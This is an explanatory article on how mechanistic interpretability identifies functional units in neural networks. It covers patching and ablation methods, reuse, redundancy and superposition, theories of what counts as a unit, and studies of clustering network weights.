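# Identifying functional units among shared and reused components in neural networks

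## Why the parts of a network are not its functional units

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Its designers fix the layout (how many layers there are and what feeds into what), and training then adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. We can identify the network's parts from its layout, such as weights, neurons, layers and, in language models, attention heads, but we can't tell from the layout what any of them is for.

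Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation. Much of this work depends on finding functional units, which are sets of parts, of directions in the network's activity, or of weights that can be treated as a single thing because they do one job. One part often serves several functions, and different sets of parts can often carry out the same function, so the architecture doesn't show where one unit ends and another begins. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls treating every part as a unit the naive approach and cites evidence against it for neurons, attention heads and whole layers.

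### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. In every layer an attention block and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) take the vector as input, compute something from it, and add the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out what this gives after layer *n*, leaving aside some rescaling steps:

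state after layer *n* = token vector + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionₙ + MLPₙ)

Because each block adds its output to a running total, we can speak of one block's contribution, and any block can influence any later one, no matter how many layers separate them.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between positions in the text. It computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for every position it can access, weights each position by how well its key matches the query, and adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the residual stream. An MLP block processes each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the incoming vector, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative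 ones into zero. The outputs of σ are the block's neurons.

"Part" can therefore mean things of very different sizes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models of roughly two to four billion weights. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 parts when they counted attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they counted single MLP neurons.

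### Circuits and the experiments that find them

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that produces the model's behaviour on one task. To find one, a researcher collects prompts for the task, scores each part by how much the model's answers depend on it, and keeps the parts with high scores. The scores come from three kinds of experiment, which can all be explained with one prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model completes with "Rome".

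Ablation removes a part's contribution. To ablate the MLP block in layer 10, for example, one runs the model on the prompt, replaces the block's output with zeros or with its average over many texts, and checks whether the model still produces "Rome". But a block may matter here for reasons unrelated to the Colosseum. The prompt is also an English sentence and a statement about a location, so ablating a block that handles English or locations could make the answer wrong too.

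Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activity. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with the output of one block replaced by the saved version, and measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, so the swap preserves what they share and the score reflects only what differs between them.

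Activation patching needs a separate run for every part, which takes a lot of compute with 350,000 neurons. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the parts at once. Let M be the quantity of interest, such as the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". Let a be a part's activity on the Colosseum prompt, and a + δ its activity on the Louvre prompt. Activation patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching replaces this with ∇M · δ, the slope of M at a multiplied by the change in activity (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*). According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass cover every part for a given pair of prompts.

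The estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with exact scores for the connections between parts and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with the estimates too large by about a factor of two on average. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the nonlinear response of the layers after the patched part, which a linear estimate misses. The error may be concentrated in a few places, since *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes 80% of it in GPT-2 to four components. It seems reasonable to use attribution scores to draw up a shortlist, then patch those parts and measure the exact effects before drawing conclusions about them.

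### Reuse, redundancy and context

These experiments would identify the functional units directly if parts and functions matched one to one. But in reuse, one part or unit serves several functions, and in redundancy, different sets of parts can perform the same function. Biologists call this degeneracy when the sets differ in structure.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", which shows how naturally components can be reused. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score for "Prize". The head belongs to the circuit because the task requires it, but its function isn't specific to prizes. A head that copies the previous word would be just as useful for any other phrase whose continuation depends on two consecutive words,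 so it would also be part of the circuits for those phrases.

Redundancy is harder to see because it interferes with the measurement. A standard test prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, attention heads called "name movers" supply the name. When researchers ablate one of them, other heads that had contributed little start supplying the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backup heads compensate for about 70% of the lost contribution, so an ablation reveals only about 30% of what the original head contributed. The backup heads can also look idle while the original is intact.

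A part of a network may carry the relevant information even if patching it leaves the output unchanged. Suppose that either A or B is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting either one alone then changes nothing, because the other is still intact, although both carry the information. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, overlooks this case when it says that an unchanged output means the information was elsewhere.

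Besides plain reuse and redundancy, a further complication is that the same part can do different things depending on its inputs. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are inputs between 0 and 1. With the same weights, it outputs 0 whatever x is when y is 0, and outputs x when y is 1. Someone who tested this neuron only on prompts where y was 0 would wrongly conclude, even from accurate data, that it plays no part in transmitting x. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn that patching results hold only for the prompts used.

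### Superposition

A part that many tasks share may do one thing they all need, but a part can also do several unrelated things. The main proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and the layer represents it by a direction. The layer's activity is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly the property is present. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference.

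Training can lead features to share components because sharing loses little information when the features rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the stored number is the first minus the second. A ReLU readout treats a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second, so it goes wrong only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature occurs on 5% of inputs, that happens on one input in 400, and the readout recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The nonlinearity is essential, because the best linear readout recovers only half the variance however rare the features are.

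Their next case, three features in two dimensions, shows what superposition does to single neurons. Put the three directions 120 degrees apart, so that in terms of two neurons they are

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so A is recovered exactly, and the same is true of B and C when either is present alone. But the first neuron responds to all three features, and the second responds to B and C. Ablating the first neuron, by setting it to zero, removes A and reduces B and C to three quarters of their strength. Ablating the second instead leaves A unchanged but makes B and C impossible to tell apart, since each now gives a reading of 0.25 along both of their directions. Neither ablation removes one function while leaving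 the others unchanged.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to argue that if a network has more features than neurons, and every feature shows up in some neuron, then some neurons must be polysemantic. Attention heads may be even more prone to this, because a head outputs a whole vector, which can hold many features. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes heads as almost always polysemantic. Li and Subramani conclude that the circuits for two tasks will share a head or MLP block if the tasks use different features inside it, even if the tasks have nothing else in common.

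A polysemantic neuron is not always a sign of superposition. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features, each stored on its own neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and don't interfere with each other. The difference matters in practice because a change of coordinates completely separates the rotated features, whereas no choice of coordinates can give three features in two dimensions an axis each. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that superposition occurs in some small toy networks, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) recounts. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

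### Four parts and three tasks

An invented example brings these difficulties together. Suppose that a network has four parts, a to d, and that someone ablates each in turn and records how much performance is lost on three tasks:

| Part | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a circuit includes every part with a score above zero, the circuit for task 1 is {a, b, c}, the circuit for task 2 is {a, b, c, d}, and the circuit for task 3 is {c, d}. A common measure of similarity between two circuits is their Jaccard overlap, the number of parts they share divided by the number found in either. Tasks 1 and 2 share three parts out of four, an overlap of 3/4. Tasks 2 and 3 share two out of four, or 1/2. Tasks 1 and 3 share only c, which gives 1/4.

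Parts a and b have identical scores, which suggests that they belong to the same functional unit. Part d seems separate from them because removing a and b harms task 1 but not task 3, while removing d harms task 3 but not task 1, a pattern known as a double dissociation. This suggests that the network has two functional units, but leaves open how to classify c.

The scores of c are the sum of the scores of a and d: (1, 2, 1) = (1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1). c may contain two mechanisms, one that works with a and b and another that works with d. In that case there are two units, each containing part of c, and c scores twice as high on task 2 because that task uses both mechanisms. Alternatively, c may do a single job that all three tasks depend on, task 2 most of all, like the head that copies the previous word. In that case there are three units: {a, b}, {c} and {d}. Assigning each part to the group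 it most resembles doesn't settle the question, because c is equally similar to both groups (the cosine between the score profiles is 0.87 in each case). Merging circuits whenever they share a part puts the entire network in one unit.

The Jaccard overlaps cannot settle the question, because they reflect only that part c is present in all three circuits and discard the value 2. Making progress would require looking inside c, for example for one direction in its output that matters to tasks 1 and 2 and another that matters to tasks 2 and 3. Redundancy would add to the problem, because a fifth part that took over whenever part a was missing would score zero in every column, and a's score would understate its contribution.

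Whether c contains one mechanism or two matters to anyone who wants to change the network. Suppose an editor wants to remove task 3 and keep task 1. Ablating d alone leaves c's contribution to task 3 in place. Ablating both c and d removes the whole circuit for task 3 but, if the losses are additive, also removes a third of what supports task 1 and three fifths of what supports task 2. If c contains two mechanisms, the editor could remove only the one that works with d and leave task 1 intact, which would be impossible if c does a single job.

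Some editing methods change particular weight matrices to alter a stored fact. Li and Subramani caution that this may disturb other behaviours if the same matrices support many tasks. Mueller and colleagues report that interventions on whole layers often have unintended side effects. According to Barez and colleagues, even locating a function correctly does not guarantee control over it. One reason is backup behaviour, where a function can survive the removal of the part that normally performs it.

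## What theory says a functional unit is

Whether part c in the four-part example holds one mechanism or two depends partly on what we count as a functional unit. A reused part like c matters to several tasks, which rules out the simplest criterion, that each function has its own parts. Under that criterion, we would find units by sorting the parts into groups, and c could belong to only one. The other criteria all allow some sharing of parts, but they draw the boundaries between units differently, and redundancy is a problem for most of them.

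### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A set of parts is necessary for a task if the network fails without it, and sufficient if the network can still do the task with everything else ablated. Circuit researchers mostly look for sufficient sets. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so they prefer a minimal set, which is no longer sufficient if any part is removed.

The tests for necessity and sufficiency agree when there is no redundancy. If a task needs both A and B, each part is necessary and the only minimal sufficient set is {A, B}. But if either A or B is enough, there are two minimal sufficient sets, {A} and {B}, and neither part is necessary on its own, although the task fails if both are missing. We could count A and B as two units with the same job or as one unit with a spare. We can use ablations to establish this redundancy, but not to choose between the two counts.

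Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can do the same job, is found throughout biology. In the genetic code, for example, six different triplets of bases specify the amino acid leucine. They also pointed out that such parts may do the same thing in one context and different things in another. Two circuits in a neural network may therefore be interchangeable on one task but not on another, so it would be risky to merge them into one unit after testing a single task.

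An experiment on mice shows how to detect redundancy. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe it as a model for work on artificial networks. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity went off course and then quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side could therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other. If the experimenters had only silenced one side at a time, each would have looked dispensable.

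Neuroscience also has a theory of reuse. Michael Anderson argued in 2010 that evolution and learning often put existing brain circuits to new uses while keeping the old ones. Broca's area, which neurologists have long associated with speech, is also active when people imitate movements. Anderson distinguishes a circuit's working, the operation it performs, from the many uses the rest of the brain makes of it. On this view we should define a unit by its working, and c could be a single unit with three uses, like the attention head that copies the previous word. But the theory assumes that a local circuit has one working, and superposition gives us a reason to doubt that in an artificial network.

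In 2007, the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposed a test he called mutual manipulability for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the mechanism does, and activating the mechanism should change what the part does. Requiring influence in both directions excludes background conditions. For example, stopping someone's heart ruins their memory for phone numbers, but recalling a phone number hardly affects the heart. The block that handles English in the Colosseum example is also a background condition, because it does much the same on any English sentence.

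Redundant parts pass Craver's mutual manipulability test in only one direction, because starting the task changes their activity but changing one of them doesn't change the answer. Shared parts pass in both directions for every task that uses them. The test would therefore place the shared part c in all three mechanisms, but it wouldn't show whether c performs the same operation in each.

### Double dissociation and Plaut's objection

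A double dissociation compares two tasks directly, which makes it better suited to separating functions. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea in 1955 for patients with brain injuries, and *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reconstructs the reasoning. Suppose an injury impairs visual discrimination but leaves touch intact. The damaged area may be specific to vision, or it may serve both senses, with vision more vulnerable to damage. If an injury elsewhere impairs touch but spares vision, the second explanation becomes much less plausible.

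A single shared resource can still imitate the pattern if we only compare each patient's two scores. Say that task 1 holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily:

| Damage to the shared resource | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 0% | 10% |

The patient with mild damage does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the patient with severe damage does the reverse, although both tasks draw on the same resource. We can tell that damage to one resource could explain these results because the first patient beats the second on both tasks. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, explains that we can avoid this problem by looking for a crossover, in which each patient beats the other on one task. Differing amounts of damage to one resource cannot produce a crossover, as long as losing more of the resource never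 improves performance. In an artificial network, we should therefore compare the ablations on each task as well as the tasks under each ablation.

Even a crossover doesn't show that each task has its own module. Davies imagines a system in which both tasks use the same two modules, M1 and M2. If task 1 makes heavier demands on M1 and task 2 on M2, partial damage to M1 mainly harms task 1, and partial damage to M2 mainly harms task 2.

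David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) reported something similar in a trained network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives the details. The network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with hidden layers in between and extra "clean-up" units that corrected imprecise meanings. It learned 40 words. Its reading of abstract words suffered most when connections from the letters to the hidden layer were cut, and its reading of concrete words suffered most when the cut connections led to the clean-up units for meaning.

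Two patients had shown the same contrast. One could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and the other could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Plaut's network had no separate modules for the two kinds of word, although the usual reasoning would infer them from this contrast. Its concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size could differ in their effects, which makes it risky to draw conclusions from single patients.

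Bullinaria replies that the two damaged locations do contribute differently to the two kinds of words, so the remaining disagreement is about whether to call them modules. He and Nick Chater had argued in 1995 that a network that spreads its computation widely enough shows no double dissociation. In a small network, a few neurons can matter so much that removing them produces dissociations in arbitrary directions. Bullinaria finds that eliminating these artefacts can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden neurons as the task requires.

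His own simulations then weaken the general claim. He trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 200 items that followed a rule and 20 exceptions. When the exceptions appeared about 30 times as often as the regular items, he could get a crossover by removing hidden neurons in some runs and connections in others. This network had no separate sites, but he had to balance the frequencies and the amounts of damage carefully.

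Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that double dissociations can also arise by chance. They attribute the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network to the tails of a bell curve. Among many damaged copies of a network, a few will do unusually badly on one task and a few on the other. This is a bigger problem in studies of patients than of artificial networks, where we can ablate thousands of random sets of components, each the same size as the set being tested, and check whether the effect stands out.

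Bullinaria's reply seems right about Plaut's network. The two sites differ in what they do, and the double dissociation detected that difference. But it would be a mistake to name the sites after the tasks that revealed them, because units that clean up imprecise meanings are not a module for concrete words. Davies sensibly argues that a double dissociation supports separate modules only if they explain it better than the alternatives do. Redundancy can also hide a real boundary, since removing a part with a good backup impairs nothing. Later work on language models turns double dissociation into a numerical index, which has the same problems of interpretation.

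### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out the general theory of causal abstraction in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be computing and matches each of its intermediate variables to a part of the network. The match is good if giving that part the value it has on another input changes the network's output in the same way that doing this to the variable changes the algorithm's output. A functional unit is then whatever part of the network matches one variable.

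For example, we might hypothesize that a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, first computes S = a + b and then adds c. (This c is unrelated to part c.) This hypothesized algorithm computes S = 3 on a base input of (1, 2, 4) and S = 9 on a source input of (4, 5, 1). If we run the base input again but set S to 9, the algorithm gives 9 + 4 = 13.

Suppose that the network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = S + 3c and h₂ = S − c, and outputs their average, which is S + c. On the base input the neurons have the values 15 and −1, and on the source input 12 and 8. We can now copy activity from the source run into the base run:

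- Copying h₁ alone gives (12 − 1)/2 = 5.5.
- Copying h₂ alone gives (15 + 8)/2 = 11.5.
- Copying both gives (12 + 8)/2 = 10.

None of these is 13, so S is not played by either neuron alone or by the two together. But (h₁ + 3h₂)/4 always equals S, and (h₁ − h₂)/4 always equals c. If we convert the activations to these coordinates, change only S to 9, and convert back, h₁ becomes 21, h₂ becomes 5, and the output is 13, as the algorithm requires. The unit is therefore a direction in the space of both neurons' activations. *Causal Abstraction* calls this way of changing S a distributed interchange intervention.

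The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of all pairs of base and source inputs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an accuracy of 100% as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate, and large language models usually allow only approximate abstraction. The test can also rule out hypotheses. This hidden layer contains a + b and c but no separate record of b, so nothing in it could play the role of b + c in an algorithm that adds b and c first.

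Reuse causes little difficulty here, because two variables can share neurons if each has its own direction, and several tasks can use the same variable. Redundancy is harder to handle. If the network keeps two copies of S and uses their average, copying only one from the source run moves the output only halfway, so we have to treat the pair as one unit. The larger limitation is that someone has to supply the algorithm, and there is no systematic way to decide which algorithms to try.

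### The shortest description

Instead of proposing an algorithm, we could look for the division into units that lets us describe the network most briefly. The idea comes from statistics, where the minimum description length principle tells us to prefer the hypothesis with the lowest total cost:

cost = bits to describe the units + bits to say which units each input uses + bits to correct the remaining errors

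Suppose an operation takes 100 bits to describe and referring back to it takes 10. If three tasks use the operation, describing it separately for each takes 300 bits, while describing it once and referring to it three times takes 130. The shorter description treats the shared operation as a unit of its own, which is how most people would want to treat the head that copies the previous word. If part c instead contained two unrelated mechanisms, the description of every task that used only one of them would have to include both, and splitting c could make the total description shorter.

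Identical copies of a component add little to the length of a network's description, because one description covers them all. Degenerate mechanisms, which perform the same function in different ways, each need their own description. If we only want to describe the network's behaviour, though, we could leave one of them out. The result also depends on the description language and on how much error we accept. Some methods for decomposing a network's weights minimise a measure of description length, so these choices affect the units they find.

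### How many explanations fit a small network

All these criteria would be more useful if only one explanation of a given network satisfied them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is so, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They ask which logic gates the network uses to do this, and where those gates are.

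They followed the two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the circuit-first strategy, they listed the possible subnetworks and kept those that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each of these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits the neuron's activity. In the algorithm-first strategy, they started with a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and searched the network for neurons that match the formula's intermediate steps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

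The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas. Both fitted, with a combined total of 159 perfect alignments with the network.

Some of these explanations differ less than one would expect from the totals. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In several of them, one neuron in the first layer acts as NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and another as NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). A neuron in the second layer can then be read as either the OR of these two or a copy of the NAND. The two readings would differ only if NAND were 0 while NOR was 1, which cannot happen because NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR is then 0 too. Two of the formulas that fit this network also use the same neurons with the meanings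 of 0 and 1 reversed.

Other differences are substantial. One of those two formulas needs a neuron that computes OR, and two neurons in the first layer fit equally well. The gate that a neuron seems to compute can also depend on the researcher's threshold between "off" and "on". One second-layer neuron seems to compute OR when the threshold is 0.777 and "NAND but not NOR", which is XOR, when it is 0.987.

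Méloux and colleagues then varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five and trained many networks on simple gates. The median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm-first alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

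Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates the network had to compute rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. Perhaps a network that reuses its neurons for more gates has less spare capacity for alternative circuits.

These results prove that current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, since a single counterexample would be enough. More accurate measurement would not help, because the rival explanations already have perfect scores. A preference for simplicity could not single out one explanation in these experiments either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should dismiss a quite different account just because it involves one more neuron.

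We can infer much less about large models from these counts. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail, whereas a language model's task involves far more varied text. But a language model also has vastly more subsets of parts in which an alternative could be found. Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network, a classifier with two layers of 128 neurons that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few small layers, which contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the whole classifier, so the larger network has the same problem. Language models can also have more than one circuit for a task, but nobody can list all the candidates, so we don't know whether the number is closer to two or to a million.

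### One true decomposition or several

How much this matters depends on whether we expect a network to have one correct division into units. Sharkey and colleagues describe the hope of finding one as "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this phrase assumes there is one natural division, whatever we want to explain. They favour explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several overlapping models for different purposes. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is the single correct one. Similarly, the best way to divide a network may depend on whether we want to control its outputs, predict how it will generalise or detect deception.

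Pluralism deals well with explanations at different levels, but it is less clear that it deals with the XOR results. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the type of explanation, so the competing explanations they counted are all at the same level. If two explanations place OR in different neurons, we can't reconcile them by saying that they serve different purposes.

A pluralist can answer that the choice between two explanations doesn't matter if both correctly predict the effects of every intervention we care about. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic position seriously and mention a dispute in which it played a part. Critics had argued that swapping activity along a direction can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which would give a false picture of the mechanism. Defenders of the method replied in part that its explanations still let us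 predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but not for someone who wants to delete a function, because deleting a normally dormant pathway leaves the one in use untouched.

Hu and colleagues treat any proposed unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test. If a single neuron seems to carry a function, we should check whether the function survives in the rest of the population without it, and if a whole population seems to carry it, whether a few neurons would be enough. Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one song area disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a passing deficit. Sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, which explains the difference. The effect of an ablation therefore depends on how the rest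 of the system reacts as well as on what the missing part did.

To find a part's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it supposedly performs, then working out what else should change and what should stay the same when we interfere with it. If part c copies the previous word, interfering with it should cause errors on any text that needs such copying, including text unrelated to the three tasks.

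They also suggest looking for what stays constant when the details change. They cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and across models of different sizes, even though different components carried it out. They also cite work on separately trained sparse autoencoders (networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary). The individual directions varied between autoencoders, but the subspaces they covered were much the same. If such results hold widely, there may be no single correct list of components for a function, but there could still be a correct account of which operations a network performs and how they depend on one another.

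## Clusters in the weights and activity of trained networks

Researchers cluster neurons by how strongly they connect or how similarly they behave, hoping the groups turn out to be functional units. Unlike testing a hypothesized algorithm or looking for a double dissociation, clustering doesn't require any idea of what the network does.

### The network as a graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. A good group has strong edges inside it and weak edges to the rest of the network. To score a division into k groups X₁, …, Xₖ, they use the normalised cut, or n-cut:

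n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X. vol(X) is the total edge strength of the group's neurons, which counts internal edges twice, once from each end. A group with a volume of 10 and edges of total strength 2 leaving it adds 0.2 to the n-cut. A lone neuron has no internal edges, so it adds 1, which discourages divisions that cut off a single neuron. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's edge strength that leaves the group.

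There are far too many possible divisions to check them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering to find a good one:

1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix A and each neuron's total edge strength on the diagonal of a matrix D. Compute the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons get similar numbers.
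3. Treat the k numbers for each neuron as the coordinates of a point, and group the points with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

If the network consisted of k disconnected pieces, all the neurons in a piece would land on the same point. But the algorithm also returns k groups for a network with no interesting structure, and some divisions will look better than others just because the weights are uneven. Pruning makes this worse because it removes most of the weights after training, leaving many pairs of neurons unconnected. We therefore need to compare the trained network with copies whose weights have been randomly rearranged. Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer, then cluster the shuffled copies in the same way.

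### Trained networks against shuffled ones

An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used 320 shuffles per network and divided each network into four groups. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified small images of digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) or assorted objects (CIFAR-10). Pruning removed 90% of their weights. Half of the networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The percentages below are the reported n-cuts divided by four.

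| Dataset | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Edge strength leaving its group, trained | The same, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
| MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 9 of 10 | 46% | 50% |

Most of the networks were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies, but not by much. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were less clusterable than all of theirs. The shuffled copies of a network have scores almost identical to one another, so a difference of one or two percentage points is enough to set the network apart from all of them. Even in the best case, 43% of the edge strength leaves its group, and the 2020 paper describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in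 an absolute sense".

The structure seems to develop as the network learns. Twenty networks were trained on 60,000 random images with random labels, which they could not learn, and none beat all its shuffles. Ten networks memorised a smaller set of 3,000 such images, and all ten beat every shuffle. However, a few networks in related experiments beat all their shuffles without learning anything, which somewhat weakens the evidence.

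The 2021 paper extended the comparison to larger networks, mostly using 12 groups. Six published classifiers of photographs were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 was reliably more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled versions only if training included both dropout and pruning. Results changed little between 4 and 12 groups, but with two groups no network was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled versions.

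Filan and colleagues also tested whether parallel subtasks produce clusters. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the digits were the same and the network named them. In the other they differed and the network gave the last digit of their sum, a task that should favor processing the two halves separately at first. The addition networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, as expected, but their absolute n-cuts were no lower.

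These graphs use absolute weights, so they can't distinguish excitation from suppression. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a score that retains both the sign and the direction of each connection. The score rises when groups have more positive internal connections than expected by chance, and falls when they have more negative ones. It isn't clear that this suits functional units better, because a unit that computes "A or B, but not both" needs internal suppression, which would lower the score for grouping its neurons together.

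### Whether the clusters have functions

The n-cut describes only connections, so Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined what the clusters do. In an ideal modular network, each cluster would perform one necessary subtask that no other cluster performs. They therefore measured whether each cluster is important, meaning that ablating it lowers accuracy, and coherent, meaning that its neurons respond to related things. They compared each cluster, one layer at a time, with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

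In every network tested by ablation, more clusters than expected were unusually important, but the average cluster was sometimes no more important than a random group. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means as important as a random group, clusters based on weights averaged 1.2 in a network trained on ImageNet (a large set of photographs) and 0.68 in one trained on CIFAR-10. The method can therefore find some important groups even when most of the groups it finds are not unusually important.

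Hod and colleagues got different results for coherence depending on how they measured it. The clusters usually scored better than random groups on how strongly a single synthetic image could excite the whole group. But when the measure was whether ablation harmed some classes of image much more than others, the clusters scored worse than random groups in every network tested. In the ImageNet network, ablating a cluster did more damage overall than ablating a random group but spread it more evenly across the classes. We'd expect this if clusters do jobs that many classes need, such as detecting a texture, though we can't tell from this result what those jobs are. Hod and colleagues recommend using clusters to decide which groups deserve closer study.

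They also tried a graph with edges based on how strongly the neurons' activity correlates, which worked about as well as using the weights. But two neurons can respond to the same inputs and have different effects. For example, two neurons might both detect a loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for 8 and the other raises the score for 9. They belong together if we group neurons by their inputs, but not by their effects.

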